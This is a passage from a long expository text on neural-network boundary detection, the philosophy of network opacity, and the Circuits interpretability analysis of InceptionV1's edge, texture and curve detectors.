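Here p is the network's output at a pixel and β is the share of pixels that are not on a boundary, about 0.9. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pixels are on a boundary, and a network ignores the photograph and outputs the same p everywhere. With equal weights, its loss is lowest at p = 0.1, which marks almost nothing as a boundary. With HED's weights, the boundary pixels have a total weight of 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the others have the same total, 900 × 0.1 = 90. The best constant output is then 0.5, so the network can no longer keep its loss low by missing boundaries.

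This has a side effect. If a pixel has a 30% chance of being on a human-drawn line, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

Human-drawn boundary lines are often a pixel or two off, so several neighboring pixels may each have a similar chance of being labeled as boundary. The network gives all of them a high output, so the predicted boundary is a thick band.

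People's disagreement about where the boundaries were also caused problems. Training became unstable when Xie and Tu trained the deep stages, which produce coarse maps, to reproduce every faint line that anyone had drawn. They solved this by counting a pixel as boundary only if at least three people had marked it.

They had only 200 training photographs, so they also rotated and mirrored each one to make 32 versions. When they moved 100 of the test photographs into the training set and tested on the rest, the average score rose to 0.797. A later version, trained on photographs at several sizes, reached 0.790 on the normal test.

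### Newer detectors and thinner lines

Since 2015, researchers have tried most of the major new designs in computer vision on this problem, including transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly, and diffusion models, which produce a boundary map by removing noise step by step. *EasyControlEdge* (2026) adapts FLUX.1-dev, a large image generator, to draw edges. The PEdger++ scores in the table below are from *PEdger++* (Fu, Li and Guo, 2025), and the others are from *MatchED* (Çetinkaya, Kalkan and Akbaş, 2026).

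| Detector | Year | Main design | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HED | 2015 | Convolutional | 0.788 |
| BDCN | 2019 | Convolutional | 0.817 |
| EDTER | 2022 | Transformer | 0.824 |
| DiffusionEdge | 2024 | Diffusion | 0.834 |
| SAUGE | 2025 | Transformer | 0.847 |
| PEdger++, small version | 2025 | Convolutional | 0.835 |
| PEdger++, largest version | 2025 | Convolutional | 0.857 |
| SAUGE with MatchED | 2026 | Transformer plus small convolutional network | 0.854 |

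So convolutional networks still score highest, although their lead of 0.003 means little. PiDiNet, another convolutional detector, scores 0.789 in Çetinkaya and colleagues' table and 0.807 in Fu and colleagues' table, a difference six times as large as that lead.

The small version of PEdger++ may matter more for a car than the record does. It has 716,000 parameters and processes 92 images per second. Fu and colleagues trained it together with a slower network and combined what the two had learned, but only the faster one runs after training.

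Progress has also been slower than it seems from these scores if the thickness of the lines matters. The standard evaluation thins the lines in every map before scoring it, much as Canny's method does, which hides the thick bands. Çetinkaya and colleagues also list scores without this step, and HED drops from 0.788 to 0.588 and SAUGE from 0.847 to 0.700.

Their remedy, MatchED, is a convolutional network with about 21,000 trained values, attached to the end of an existing detector. At each training step, the software pairs the detector's boundary pixels one to one with human-drawn ones, favouring pairs that are close together and detector pixels with a high output. It then moves each human label to its paired detector pixel. The detector no longer has to spread its output over a band of pixels, because the label is now where it already predicted a boundary. SAUGE with MatchED scored 0.854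 without any thinning, and PiDiNet's score rose from 0.578 to 0.800.

A thin line can still be in the wrong place. On BSDS500, MatchED can pair pixels up to about four pixels apart, matching the test's tolerance, so a line could be consistently off by a few pixels without being penalised. *Edge-Boundary-Texture Loss* (2025) points out that tolerances differ between datasets, which makes scores hard to compare, and reports that some recent work argues for a fixed tolerance of one pixel. For the lorry in the example above, that would reduce the tolerance from 26 centimetres to 6.

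### Boundaries in street scenes

For driving, researchers use Cityscapes, a collection of images taken from a car in city traffic. People have labelled the pixels by category, such as road, pavement, car or person, and boundaries lie where the label changes. A shadow on the road has no boundary because the shaded and sunlit parts are both labelled as road, and neither does a lane line, because the paint is also labelled as road. A network trained on these boundaries should learn to ignore both, so the car needs some other output to find its lane.

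CASENet, a convolutional network from 2017, adapts HED's nested design to this task. It produces a separate boundary map for each category, and a pixel can belong to two categories at once, such as where a car meets the road. The shallow stages supply precise positions, and the deepest stage supplies the category. DFF, a successor from 2019, changes the fusion step by computing the fusion weights from each image, whereas HED's five weights stay fixed after training. DFF can therefore rely more on fine detail in one part of an image and more on the deep stages in another.

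Pu and colleagues tested how well such networks separate the physical causes of edges. They relabelled the edges in all 500 BSDS photographs by cause and retrained ten existing detectors, including HED, CASENet and DFF, to produce a separate edge map for each cause. They also built their own network, RINDNet.

| Network | Reflectance (lane line) | Light (shadow) | Direction (kerb) | Distance (lorry and sky) | All edges in one map |
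|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HED | 0.412 | 0.256 | 0.457 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
| CASENet | 0.384 | 0.230 | 0.434 | 0.621 | 0.792 |
| DFF | 0.447 | 0.290 | 0.479 | 0.674 | 0.794 |
| RINDNet | 0.478 | 0.280 | 0.489 | 0.697 | 0.800 |

All four networks are much better at finding edges than at sorting them by type. Part of the drop in score comes from double counting, since a shadow's edge placed in the distance map counts as a miss in one map and a false alarm in another. But mistaking a shadow's edge for a jump in distance is the error that matters for a car. The highest scores are for jumps in distance, the type that includes most object boundaries, but even the best network scores only 0.697 on them. The test images are general photographs, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a driving network would make the same mistake on a road.

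RINDNet's design also hints at where in a network the relevant information is. It takes the features for distance and direction from the deepest of five stages, and those for reflectance and light from the first three, with some guidance from the deepest. Its average score over the four types was 0.486. The score fell to 0.452 when Pu and colleagues swapped the two sources, and to 0.467 when they used the first three stages for all four types. Deep stages seem to help with the geometry of a scene, as one would expect if judging geometry requires a wide view.

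### Which cues did the network use?

Two networks could both find the pale lorry's outline using different cues. One might have learned to detect wheels and a long box above them. The other might have learned to detect the dark strip of shadow under a vehicle, which nearly every vehicle in its training images had. Their scores on a sunny test set could be identical. Under an overcast sky the strip is much fainter, and the second network might miss the lorry.

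HED's side outputs show that a receptive field of 92 pixels is more useful than one of 5, but they don't show which kind of network HED is, because a patch 92 pixels wide contains wheels, shadows, colours and textures. RINDNet's results have the same limitation, since its deepest stage has access to all of these cues.

Zitnick and Parikh separated some of the cues that people use by showing them patches that had been cropped, flipped or recoloured. A benchmark score doesn't separate cues, because it averages over whichever ones appear in its 200 test photographs. To find out which of the two networks is in a car, an engineer would have to alter the images or examine the network's units.

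## What it means to call a network transparent or opaque

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network detects lorries by their wheels or by the shadow beneath them. The engineer can inspect every weight in the network and the result of every calculation. *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, a recorded AI3SD talk, describes it as odd that designers still call such networks opaque. Explaining a phenomenon often means describing the mechanism behind it, and the designers have complete access to the mechanism, the training data and the training procedure.

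The answer is that the two words apply to different things. An operation is an arithmetic step that the network performs, such as a convolution or a threshold. A learned feature is the property of an image that a trained unit, or a combination of units, responds to. The operations are transparent, and most of the features are opaque. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has the file can inspect every weight, every operation and every intermediate value.
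2. Training set the weights, not a designer.
3. A list of weights doesn't tell the reader what a unit responds to.
4. So a person can know all of a network's operations and not know its features.

The conclusion follows from the first and third statements alone. The one about training explains why no document supplies the missing explanation. Sobel could say what his filter was for, but nobody decided what a given unit in a boundary network should do. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives this as one of two reasons why many AI systems are obscure even to their developers. The other is their complexity. According to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, too many weights change during training for anyone to monitor them, and inspecting the finished model doesn't easily reveal which patterns it uses.

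### Why the weights are not enough

The weights determine a unit's response to every possible image, but the engineer still lacks a description of those responses, such as "wheels". Listing them all is impossible, because even a greyscale patch of 8 by 8 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10¹⁵⁴ different forms.

Suppose a unit deep in the network computes

output = max(0, 0.9u + 0.7v − 0.8w − 0.5)

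where u, v and w are the responses of three earlier units. If u responds to wheels, v to long horizontal edges and w to leaves, the unit probably responds to the sides of lorries. If u responds to dark strips on the road, the same four numbers describe a unit that looks for something else. To find out what u responds to, the engineer has to go back a layer, where the same problem comes up again, and so on down to the pixels. In the last stage of HED, the boundary network described earlier, that means going back through as many as 13 layers, most of them with hundreds of units.

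Many details of the weights are also arbitrary. If an engineer doubles all of a unit's weights and its bias, and halves the weights that later units apply to its response, the changes cancel and the network's output stays the same for every photograph. The order of the units within a layer makes no difference either, if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The 64 units in HED's first layer can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders. Two lists of weights might therefore differ at almost every position and still describe networks that draw identical boundaries.

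### A printout of every weight

HED's 13 convolutional layers have 14,714,688 weights and biases. If the engineer printed them at 500 numbers to a page, they would fill almost 30,000 pages, a stack about three metres high. The intermediate values for a single 481-by-321-pixel photograph would add about eight metres.

A full list of the network's weights can be accurate without showing which ones help it detect a shadow. Looking for the largest weights wouldn't help much in finding them, since an engineer can make any unit's weights larger or smaller without changing what the network does.

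*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already knew that both concepts applied to water, whereas the engineer doesn't know whether "wheel" or "shadow" describes anything in the network.

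### A person computing the output by hand

A clerk given the printout, the brightness values of one photograph, and instructions for multiplying and adding would need about 15,000 years to do HED's multiplications by hand. HED needs at least 47 billion of them for a photograph of that size, and the estimate assumes ten seconds for each, without breaks.

If the clerk lived long enough to finish and made no mistakes, the result would be the same boundary map that a computer produces in a fraction of a second, with a high value along the roof of the lorry. The clerk would have carried out every operation without needing to know that the numbers came from a photograph, and could explain the high value at the roof only by pointing to the calculations.

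The speed of computers may not fully explain why networks are opaque. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel objects to Humphreys's suggestion, in an earlier book, that a process would become transparent if it were slow enough for a person to examine each step. Creel argues that checking a long program this way would take longer than a human lifetime, and that even a person who finished might not understand how the steps work together or how much each one contributes.

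The clerk does gain something, which is an exact account of one result. For a given photograph, each ReLU at each position either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the clerk knows which ones do which, and which values the network keeps when it shrinks its grids, everything before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1 reduces to a single weighted sum of pixels:

score at the roof = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

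There are well over 100,000 coefficients, and they apply only to this photograph. With the pair of opposite filters described earlier, for example, every coefficient changes sign when the edge goes from bright to dark instead of dark to bright.

The clerk could make a simple heat map by colouring in the pixels that contributed most. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that such maps help when the highlighted pixels together look like something a person recognises. Here they might form a patch around the lorry's wheels. The patch would also include the shadow between the wheels, so the engineer would still not know whether the wheels or the shadow mattered.

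The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can step through the calculation for a prediction in reasonable time. Creel replies that following one input to one output isn't enough to make the whole model transparent, because the easiest path through a program may be one that immediately produces an error message and shows little about how the rest of the program works.

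### What philosophers mean by opacity

Most of the later literature starts from a definition Humphreys gave when writing about scientific simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the parts that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys left open which elements are relevant. He mentions that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as an important part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include.

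How opaque HED is depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are the arithmetic steps, HED is essentially opaque to everyone, because a person can check any single step but can't survey all 47 billion. If they are the features, HED is opaque today, but perhaps not essentially. An engineer who knew the features might not care about most of the steps, just as someone who knows that the Sobel filter estimates a gradient doesn't need to recheck each product.

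This definition of opacity also covers human minds, which a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes as often opaque to each other and to themselves. One example is the driver who brakes for the pale lorry but can't explain how they saw it.

Creel replaces the single notion with three:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output.
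- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

HED involves two algorithms, one that trains the network and one that training produces. The first is functionally transparent because Xie and Tu published it. Nobody can state the second, except to say that it uses the learned weights to turn photographs into boundary maps. Creel makes the same point about deep networks in general. With the weights and the image, a person could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense would know how the code carries out the algorithm. They still wouldn't know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

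Run transparency matters in a car because some faults are in neither the algorithm nor the code. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. For a car, run transparency would mean having a record of the exact frame, the state of the camera and the values in the chip when the network missed a lorry. An investigator could have all of this and still not know what the network normally looks for.

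Creel argues that a system can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others. For example, popular scientific software can have readable code and still be structurally opaque. Cosmologists found previously unknown coding errors by running the same model in two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and comparing the results.

Philosophers have also asked what an explanation of a network's behaviour should refer to. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say, in general, how the training data led to its weights. HED is opaque in both ways, but a filter with two weights, trained on a thousand photographs in random order, would be only training-opaque. An engineer could see that it subtracts one pixel's value from its neighbour's, but couldn't tell which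 photographs led to the weights' exact values.

A related distinction is between how a network learned and what it learned. How-opacity concerns the way training changes the network in response to data, while what-opacity concerns the properties of the data that its success depends on. An engineer can reduce one without reducing the other. Someone who plots the loss and the weights throughout training may understand the process much better without learning how the network recognises lorries. Someone else might erase the dark strips from the test photographs, find that the network now misses half the vehicles, and so learn what it relies on without knowing anything about its training. The engineer's question about wheels and shadows concerns what the network learned and how it uses that at inference, when it processes a new image.

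### Marr's levels

David Marr, whose four types of edge appeared earlier, also proposed that an explanation of a system that processes information should cover three levels. Zednik applies them to trained networks by attaching questions to each level. For a boundary network they look like this:

| Level | Question | What an answer would contain | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do? | The boundary map for each photograph | The map for any photograph they run |
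| Computational | Why does it do that? | The regularity in the street that the maps follow | Part of it, from tests |
| Algorithmic | How does it do it? | The features and how they combine | Little for most networks |
| Implementational | Where does it happen? | The chips and memory that hold each value | All of it, if they have the hardware records |

Here, explaining why a system behaves as it does means identifying what in the environment makes that behaviour appropriate. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Its developers knew what it did on every photograph they had, but were wrong about why. A boundary network that depends on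 the strip under a vehicle would be a similar case.

Creel's functional transparency roughly matches the algorithmic level, and run transparency the implementational one. In these terms, the argument from operations to features is that engineers know almost everything about where the network's values are and can produce any of them, but this tells them little about how the network detects boundaries.

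A short explanation may not always exist. Marr allowed for problems that a system solves through many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If HED finds some boundaries this way, no list of features shorter than the network itself will fully explain them. The argument doesn't rule this out and can't show how common it is.

### Is training to blame, or size?

Training is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. People wrote the climate models that Creel discusses, but over the years they added many local fixes that had no theoretical motivation, just to make the models run. The result can be a program whose overall algorithm nobody can state. Conversely, training set all the weights in AlexNet's first layer, yet anyone can recognise its striped filters. Training removes the designer's intention as a source of information, but people can sometimes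 understand parts of a network without it.

Some philosophers think neural networks are hard to understand mainly because they are large. They take a simple model that everyone understands, add one property of neural networks, and see whether the model becomes hard to understand. Adding thresholds doesn't have this effect, since the pair of ReLUs that computes |z| is easy to follow. Adding a few intermediate quantities without everyday names doesn't either. Training on small batches in random order makes it hard to say where the weights came from, but not what the finished model does. Size, however, makes even simple models hard to understand.

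On one view, a deep network is opaque in the same way as any other very large model, because it is too large for anyone to follow. Martin and colleagues' weighted sum of differences in brightness, colour and texture is small enough to understand. It gives a high probability at the edge of a hedge because the colour and texture change there. But if the formula had a million terms, each with a named cue, 600,000 small contributions might outweigh 400,000 others at a given point. No one could keep all of these in mind, so no one could say why the total was high, even though the formula would still be only a weighted sum.

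This seems right as far as it goes, but not knowing what the numbers stand for is a separate obstacle from having too many of them. With a million named cues, the engineer can group them and report that texture accounted for 70% of the total and colour for 20%. HED's convolutional layers have only 4,224 units, but the engineer can't group them like this without first finding out what they respond to.

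Size is also difficult to measure in a way that matches how hard something is to understand. Applying one Sobel filter to a whole photograph takes about 1.4 million multiplications, but is no harder to understand than applying it at one point. The number of different weights is a better guide, though still imperfect. Printed out, the weights of the small version of PEdger++ would fit on 1,432 pages and those of MatchED on 42, but a reader would learn little from even those 42 pages about how MatchED determines where to put a line.

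Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Humphreys's definition of opacity with working scientists' complaints. Opacity in Humphreys's sense applies to some machine learning and explains part of the scientists' difficulty. They also have difficulty because they currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. If that is correct, a smaller boundary network would help, but researchers would still have to develop higher-level descriptions of it.

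### Are there features in the network at all?

The argument assumes that the network contains features to find. Some philosophers of science deny this, at least if "features" means that the network has its own internal model of the street. In their view, a model is a tool that a thinking person uses to represent something. People gave every symbol in Barrow and Tenenbaum's formula for image brightness a meaning before they used it, but in a boundary network they gave meanings only to the input (brightness) and the output (boundary or not). Everything in between is an adjustable number. These philosophers accept that researchers can match some units with edges or colours, but they consider talk of the network's internal model a metaphor for what people can learn by interpreting the network.

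*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) raises the related worry that many attempts to interpret networks assume the networks represent more than anyone has established. The evidence then fits too many interpretations, and no result could show that the chosen one is wrong.

The argument from operations to features requires much less than an internal model. A smoke alarm may respond to steam as well as smoke, whatever its manufacturer intended and whether or not anyone is at home. Similarly, a unit responds strongly to some images and weakly to others, and its response raises or lowers the value at the lorry's roof. The engineer can be ignorant of these facts even if the network does not "mean" anything. The argument therefore does not have to answer the philosophers' objection, unlike the more ambitious approach described in the essay *What the hell is a representation,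 anyway?*, in which researchers treat a model as representing features of its inputs and use those representations to explain how it performs a task and why it sometimes fails.

The objection does apply to labels, though. Suppose a unit responds to every wheel in a hundred photographs. It might respond equally to manhole covers, or to any dark disc near a horizontal line. The engineer chose the label "wheel detector", and the photographs can't show that it is right if they contain no other dark discs.

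### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine make it also depend on the person's purpose and background knowledge. Computer scientists usually consider a deep network more opaque than a set of explicit rules. Researchers who study human vision may find the network less opaque, because it can show how something built a little like a brain might perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find both equally opaque, since neither reveals the biological mechanism.

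Zednik makes a similar point by listing the people who deal with a system, including its operators, its builders, its inspectors and those affected by its decisions. After a collision with the pale lorry, an investigator may need to recover the values held in the car's hardware. A driver would benefit more from a plain warning that the system can miss pale vehicles against a bright sky. An engineer repairing the network needs to know which features failed, so the same network could be transparent enough for the driver but too opaque for the engineer.

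Once the person and the purpose are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether that person knows what they need to know, so the gap between operations and features is more than a matter of perspective. Facchini and Termine define access to an element as knowing both where it is and what role it plays in the whole. By that standard, the engineer with the printout has only half of what access requires, because the page number gives a weight's location but not its role. A different reader wouldn't help, since nobody knows the role of most units in most boundary networks. Whether road safety depends on anyone knowing these roles is a separate issue.

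### How to tell whether someone understands a feature

An engineer who believes that a unit responds to the strip of shadow under vehicles could test this by predicting the unit's responses, intervening on it, or rebuilding it from that description. Facchini and Termine tie understanding to the ability to explain, predict and control. Zednik's criteria for calling part of a network a feature detector are that it responds reliably when the feature is present, that few or no other parts respond in the same way, and that it significantly affects the output.

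**Prediction.** The engineer states in advance which new images will make the unit respond. An image is useful if rival descriptions of the unit disagree about it. Examples are a lorry under an overcast sky, which has wheels but hardly any dark strip beneath it, and an empty road with a band of fresh tar, which has a dark strip but no wheels.

The description can be a poor account of the unit even if the unit responds to almost every strip. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 image patches contain a strip, and that the unit responds to 95 of them. It also responds to 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 patches. Only 16% of its 590 responses are to strips, so most of its responses don't fit the description.

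Researchers can also use prediction to choose between two accounts of a whole procedure. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that work out nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). After reading the 3, a network that solves the inner bracket first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such values from the first one's units, and the running total fitted better. As Zednik notes, it isn't clear how to use this method to change a network's behaviour. The second network may also read values that play no part in the first one's output.

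In an **intervention**, the engineer changes something and checks whether the output changes as the description implies. If the unit detects strips, setting its response to zero should weaken the outlines of vehicles in sunny frames but not the outline of the kerb. Forcing the unit to respond to an empty road should make a false outline more likely. The engineer can also edit the strip out of the photograph instead of changing the network.

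In another experiment that Zednik discusses, Bau and colleagues worked with networks that generate pictures of churches and their surroundings. They identified units associated with trees. They could remove trees by switching those units off, or add trees by switching them on, without spoiling the rest of the picture. This is much stronger evidence of what a unit does than a match between the unit and a label.

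A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If the outlines stay the same, the description may be wrong, another unit may also respond to the strip, or the feature may be spread over so many units that switching off one has little effect. If the whole map deteriorates, the intervention has probably produced a combination of values that never occurred in training.

**Reconstruction** is the most demanding of the three. The engineer writes a small program from the description alone, without copying the unit's weights, and replaces the unit with it. If the description is complete, the network should work as well as before. Lindeberg and colleagues provide only a partial example, because the eight formulas they substituted for ConvNeXt's filters reproduce the filters' shapes but not what the deeper units respond to.

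The engineer can measure success by how much of the unit's contribution the substitute restores:

share restored = (score with substitute − score with unit off) / (original score − score with unit off)

Suppose HED's boundary score drops from 0.782 to 0.770 with the unit off and returns to 0.780 with the substitute. The substitute restores 0.010 of the lost 0.012, or 83%. The remaining 17% is due to something the description leaves out.

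An average score can hide failures in the cases that matter most. If one test photograph in a thousand shows a pale lorry against a pale sky, a substitute could fail on all such photographs and still restore nearly all of the score. The engineer therefore has to compare the original unit and the substitute on those photographs separately.

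## How a boundary detector was traced through one trained network

The fullest published account of how a trained network detects object boundaries concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which was trained to identify the main object in a photograph, not to detect boundaries. Its training photographs, from ImageNet, were labelled with the kind of object they showed, such as a certain breed of dog, but not with the location of the object's outline. Some of the network's units nevertheless respond to places where one object ends and another begins, presumably because outlines help to identify objects.

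In 2020 and 2021, a group led by Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, published Circuits, a series of articles on InceptionV1. A circuit is a group of units and the weights between them that together compute a feature. A unit's weights mean little without knowledge of the earlier units, so the group started near the pixels and worked upwards. In *Zoom In*, the first article, Olah and colleagues argue that researchers who understand the features in two neighbouring layers can make sense of the weights between them.

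### How the researchers studied a unit

Their main tool was feature visualisation, which produces an artificial image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. The software starts from random noise and calculates how the unit's response would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this many times:

new x = old x + η × (∂a / ∂x)

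Here x is the value of one pixel, a is the unit's response, and η sets the step size. Training uses the same calculus to change the weights, but this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), this procedure fails on its own because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in real photographs. Blurring the image at each step suppresses these patterns, but also suppresses real edges. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions no longer reliably excite the unit. Having a second network, trained on real photographs, generate the image makes the result look realistic, but then it is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second network.

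Unlike real photographs, an optimised image can separate the cause of a response from something that merely accompanies it. Photographs of lorries tend to show the wheels and the shadow beneath them together, but an image optimised from noise should acquire wheels only if wheels raise the response.

A single optimised image can still mislead. For one unit in InceptionV1's sixth layer, the image had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images at once, favouring images that differed from each other. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a fur-like texture. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

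The researchers compared the optimised images with the ImageNet photographs that made each unit respond most strongly. The photographs show what a unit responds to in practice, but not why. Many of the photographs for one supposed curve detector show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers calculated how much each earlier unit had contributed to its response, then optimised new images to excite those earlier units in proportion to their contributions. The new images showed curves.

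The group also drew artificial test images, such as arcs of a chosen radius and angle, and measured how the response changed as they varied one property at a time. Neuroscientists have long tested brain cells this way.

Finally, the researchers examined the weights. The weights from one unit to another form a small grid, often 5 × 5, that shows where the earlier unit's response raises or lowers the later unit's response. The researchers labelled each unit with its optimised image, as a programmer gives a variable a meaningful name. Many connections in the fourth and fifth layers pass through two convolutions with a ReLU in between. To simplify these, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and left out the ReLU.

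### From edges to lines and textures

The group concentrated on the first five layers, where only a few steps of calculation separate a unit from the pixels.

| Layer | Units | Examples of what its units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges with a certain side brighter, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges with either side brighter |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, fine and coarse textures |
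| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, changes from fine to coarse texture |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, parted fur |

The first layer consists mostly of Gabor-like filters and colour-contrast filters. These filters are messier than those in newer versions of the network, probably because the training methods of the time had little effect on early layers. The Gabor-like filters almost always come in opposite-sign pairs, as in AlexNet.

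The second layer combines the members of these pairs. Its filters are 1 × 1, so a single weight connects each first-layer unit to each second-layer unit. A typical edge unit has positive weights for several Gabor-like filters at similar angles, including opposite-sign partners. It therefore responds to an edge whichever side is darker, and its response changes little when the edge shifts slightly. Neuroscientists call brain cells with this behaviour complex cells.

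Third-layer filters are 3 × 3, so they can detect how edge responses are arranged in space. Several edge responses in a row make a line, and responses at gradually changing angles make a curve. About a quarter of the units respond best to a single long line. None of these units responds only to its preferred shape, so a line detector also responds moderately to a small curve that touches the line. Other third-layer units respond to texture in any direction, and these are important for detecting boundaries.

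### High-low frequency detectors

A pattern's spatial frequency is how rapidly its brightness alternates across space. Leaves and gravel have a high spatial frequency, while a clear sky or a blurred background has a low one. While cataloguing the early layers, the researchers unexpectedly found 15 units in the fourth layer that respond to a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other.

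*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes photographs that activate these units. Many show a detailed object, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in focus against a blurred background. Others show the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The units therefore often respond at object boundaries, but they also respond where texture changes and there is no boundary.

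To test this description, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 units covered the full circle.

The weights supported the explanation that the network built these detectors from units that respond to fine or coarse texture anywhere, by giving them different weights on the two sides of the boundary. One alternative was that it used earlier units that already responded to a change of texture in a certain direction. For one detector, most of the strong connections came from units that raised its response on the left and lowered it on the right, or the reverse. The same two groups of third-layer units appeared for all 15 detectors, with the pattern of weights rotated.

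The researchers confirmed the grouping with a standard method called non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the weight from each third-layer unit u at each position p as

weight(u, p) ≈ h(u) × H(p) + l(u) × L(p)

The nonnegative numbers h(u) and l(u) measure how much unit u belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency components. H(p) and L(p), which can be positive or negative, measure how each component affects the detector at position p. When the researchers tested the two components with single-frequency patterns at various angles, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, almost regardless of the angle.

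H and L are close to mirror images, because wherever one component raises the detector's response, the other lowers it. A detector for fine texture on the left therefore computes roughly

response = max(0, (fine on left − fine on right) + (coarse on right − coarse on left))

Some invented values show what this means in a street:

| Left and right | Fine, left | Fine, right | Coarse, left | Coarse, right | Response |
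|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and smooth wall | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Sunlit and shaded road | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hazy sky and pale lorry | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In a real photograph, the texture of the shaded road would be somewhat fainter, so the response there might not be exactly zero. Texture still clearly helps distinguish the hedge's boundary from the shadow's edge, but it doesn't help with the lorry.

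The two-component description leaves out some details. For example, one third-layer unit, number 181, already responds to a contrast between textures. If the detectors used that contrast, their weights from this unit should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the weights follow the pattern of the high-frequency component, perhaps because the unit responds more strongly to fine texture in general.

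Entezari and Bair (2019) had separately described "blur-contrast boundary units" and predicted that the visual cortex might contain similar ones. Their description makes it less likely that the Circuits group saw a pattern in InceptionV1 that wasn't there.

### Unit 345

The fifth layer, mixed3b, contains units that respond to object boundaries, and the best-documented example is unit 345. It detects vertical boundaries by combining evidence from texture changes, edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Line ends are useful because objects hide what is behind them. A lane line that stops at a car's bumper, for instance, probably continues under the car.

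The texture evidence comes from the high-low frequency detectors. Unit 345 has strong positive weights, arranged along a vertical line, for detectors of a left-to-right change in texture. The weights are similar whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, so the unit responds to a leafy hedge on either side of a smooth wall. Similarly, the second-layer edge units respond to an edge whether the lighter side is on the left or the right.

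Unit 345 therefore adds up much the same cues that Martin and colleagues chose by hand for their formula. InceptionV1 learned its cues while being trained to classify images of things such as dogs and cars.

These weights suggest that, in the street scene, unit 345 would respond strongly where an upright edge of the hedge meets the wall, since brightness, colour and texture all change there. At the shadow's rim, it would receive strong input from the edge detectors but little from the others. At the lorry's rear edge against the sky, all its inputs would be weak. The weights alone don't show whether the shadow or the lorry would produce the larger response, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no test of unit 345 on scenes like these.

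The texture cue may also be less useful to a car than to InceptionV1. Photographers often leave the background blurred, whereas a car's camera usually keeps most of the street in focus. In a car, a detector trained on ordinary photographs would then have to depend more on differences between the surfaces themselves.

The high-low frequency detectors seem to serve mainly to support boundary detectors. When the researchers ranked the units of mixed3b by the total strength of their connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight of the top 20 were involved in detecting boundaries. Some connections are negative. For example, unit 314, which responds to a pair of boundaries, has negative weights for texture changes where the object should continue without a break.

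### Testing a curve detector

The group tested curve detectors much more thoroughly than boundary detectors. Researchers already agreed that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about detectors for things like ears and cars. Curves lie between the two and are also easy to draw.

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The researchers examined one of them, unit 3b:379, in the most detail. It responded at about 11% of the places they sampled in ImageNet photographs, usually weakly. Strong responses were far rarer, but the images that produced them reliably contained curves at the expected angle.

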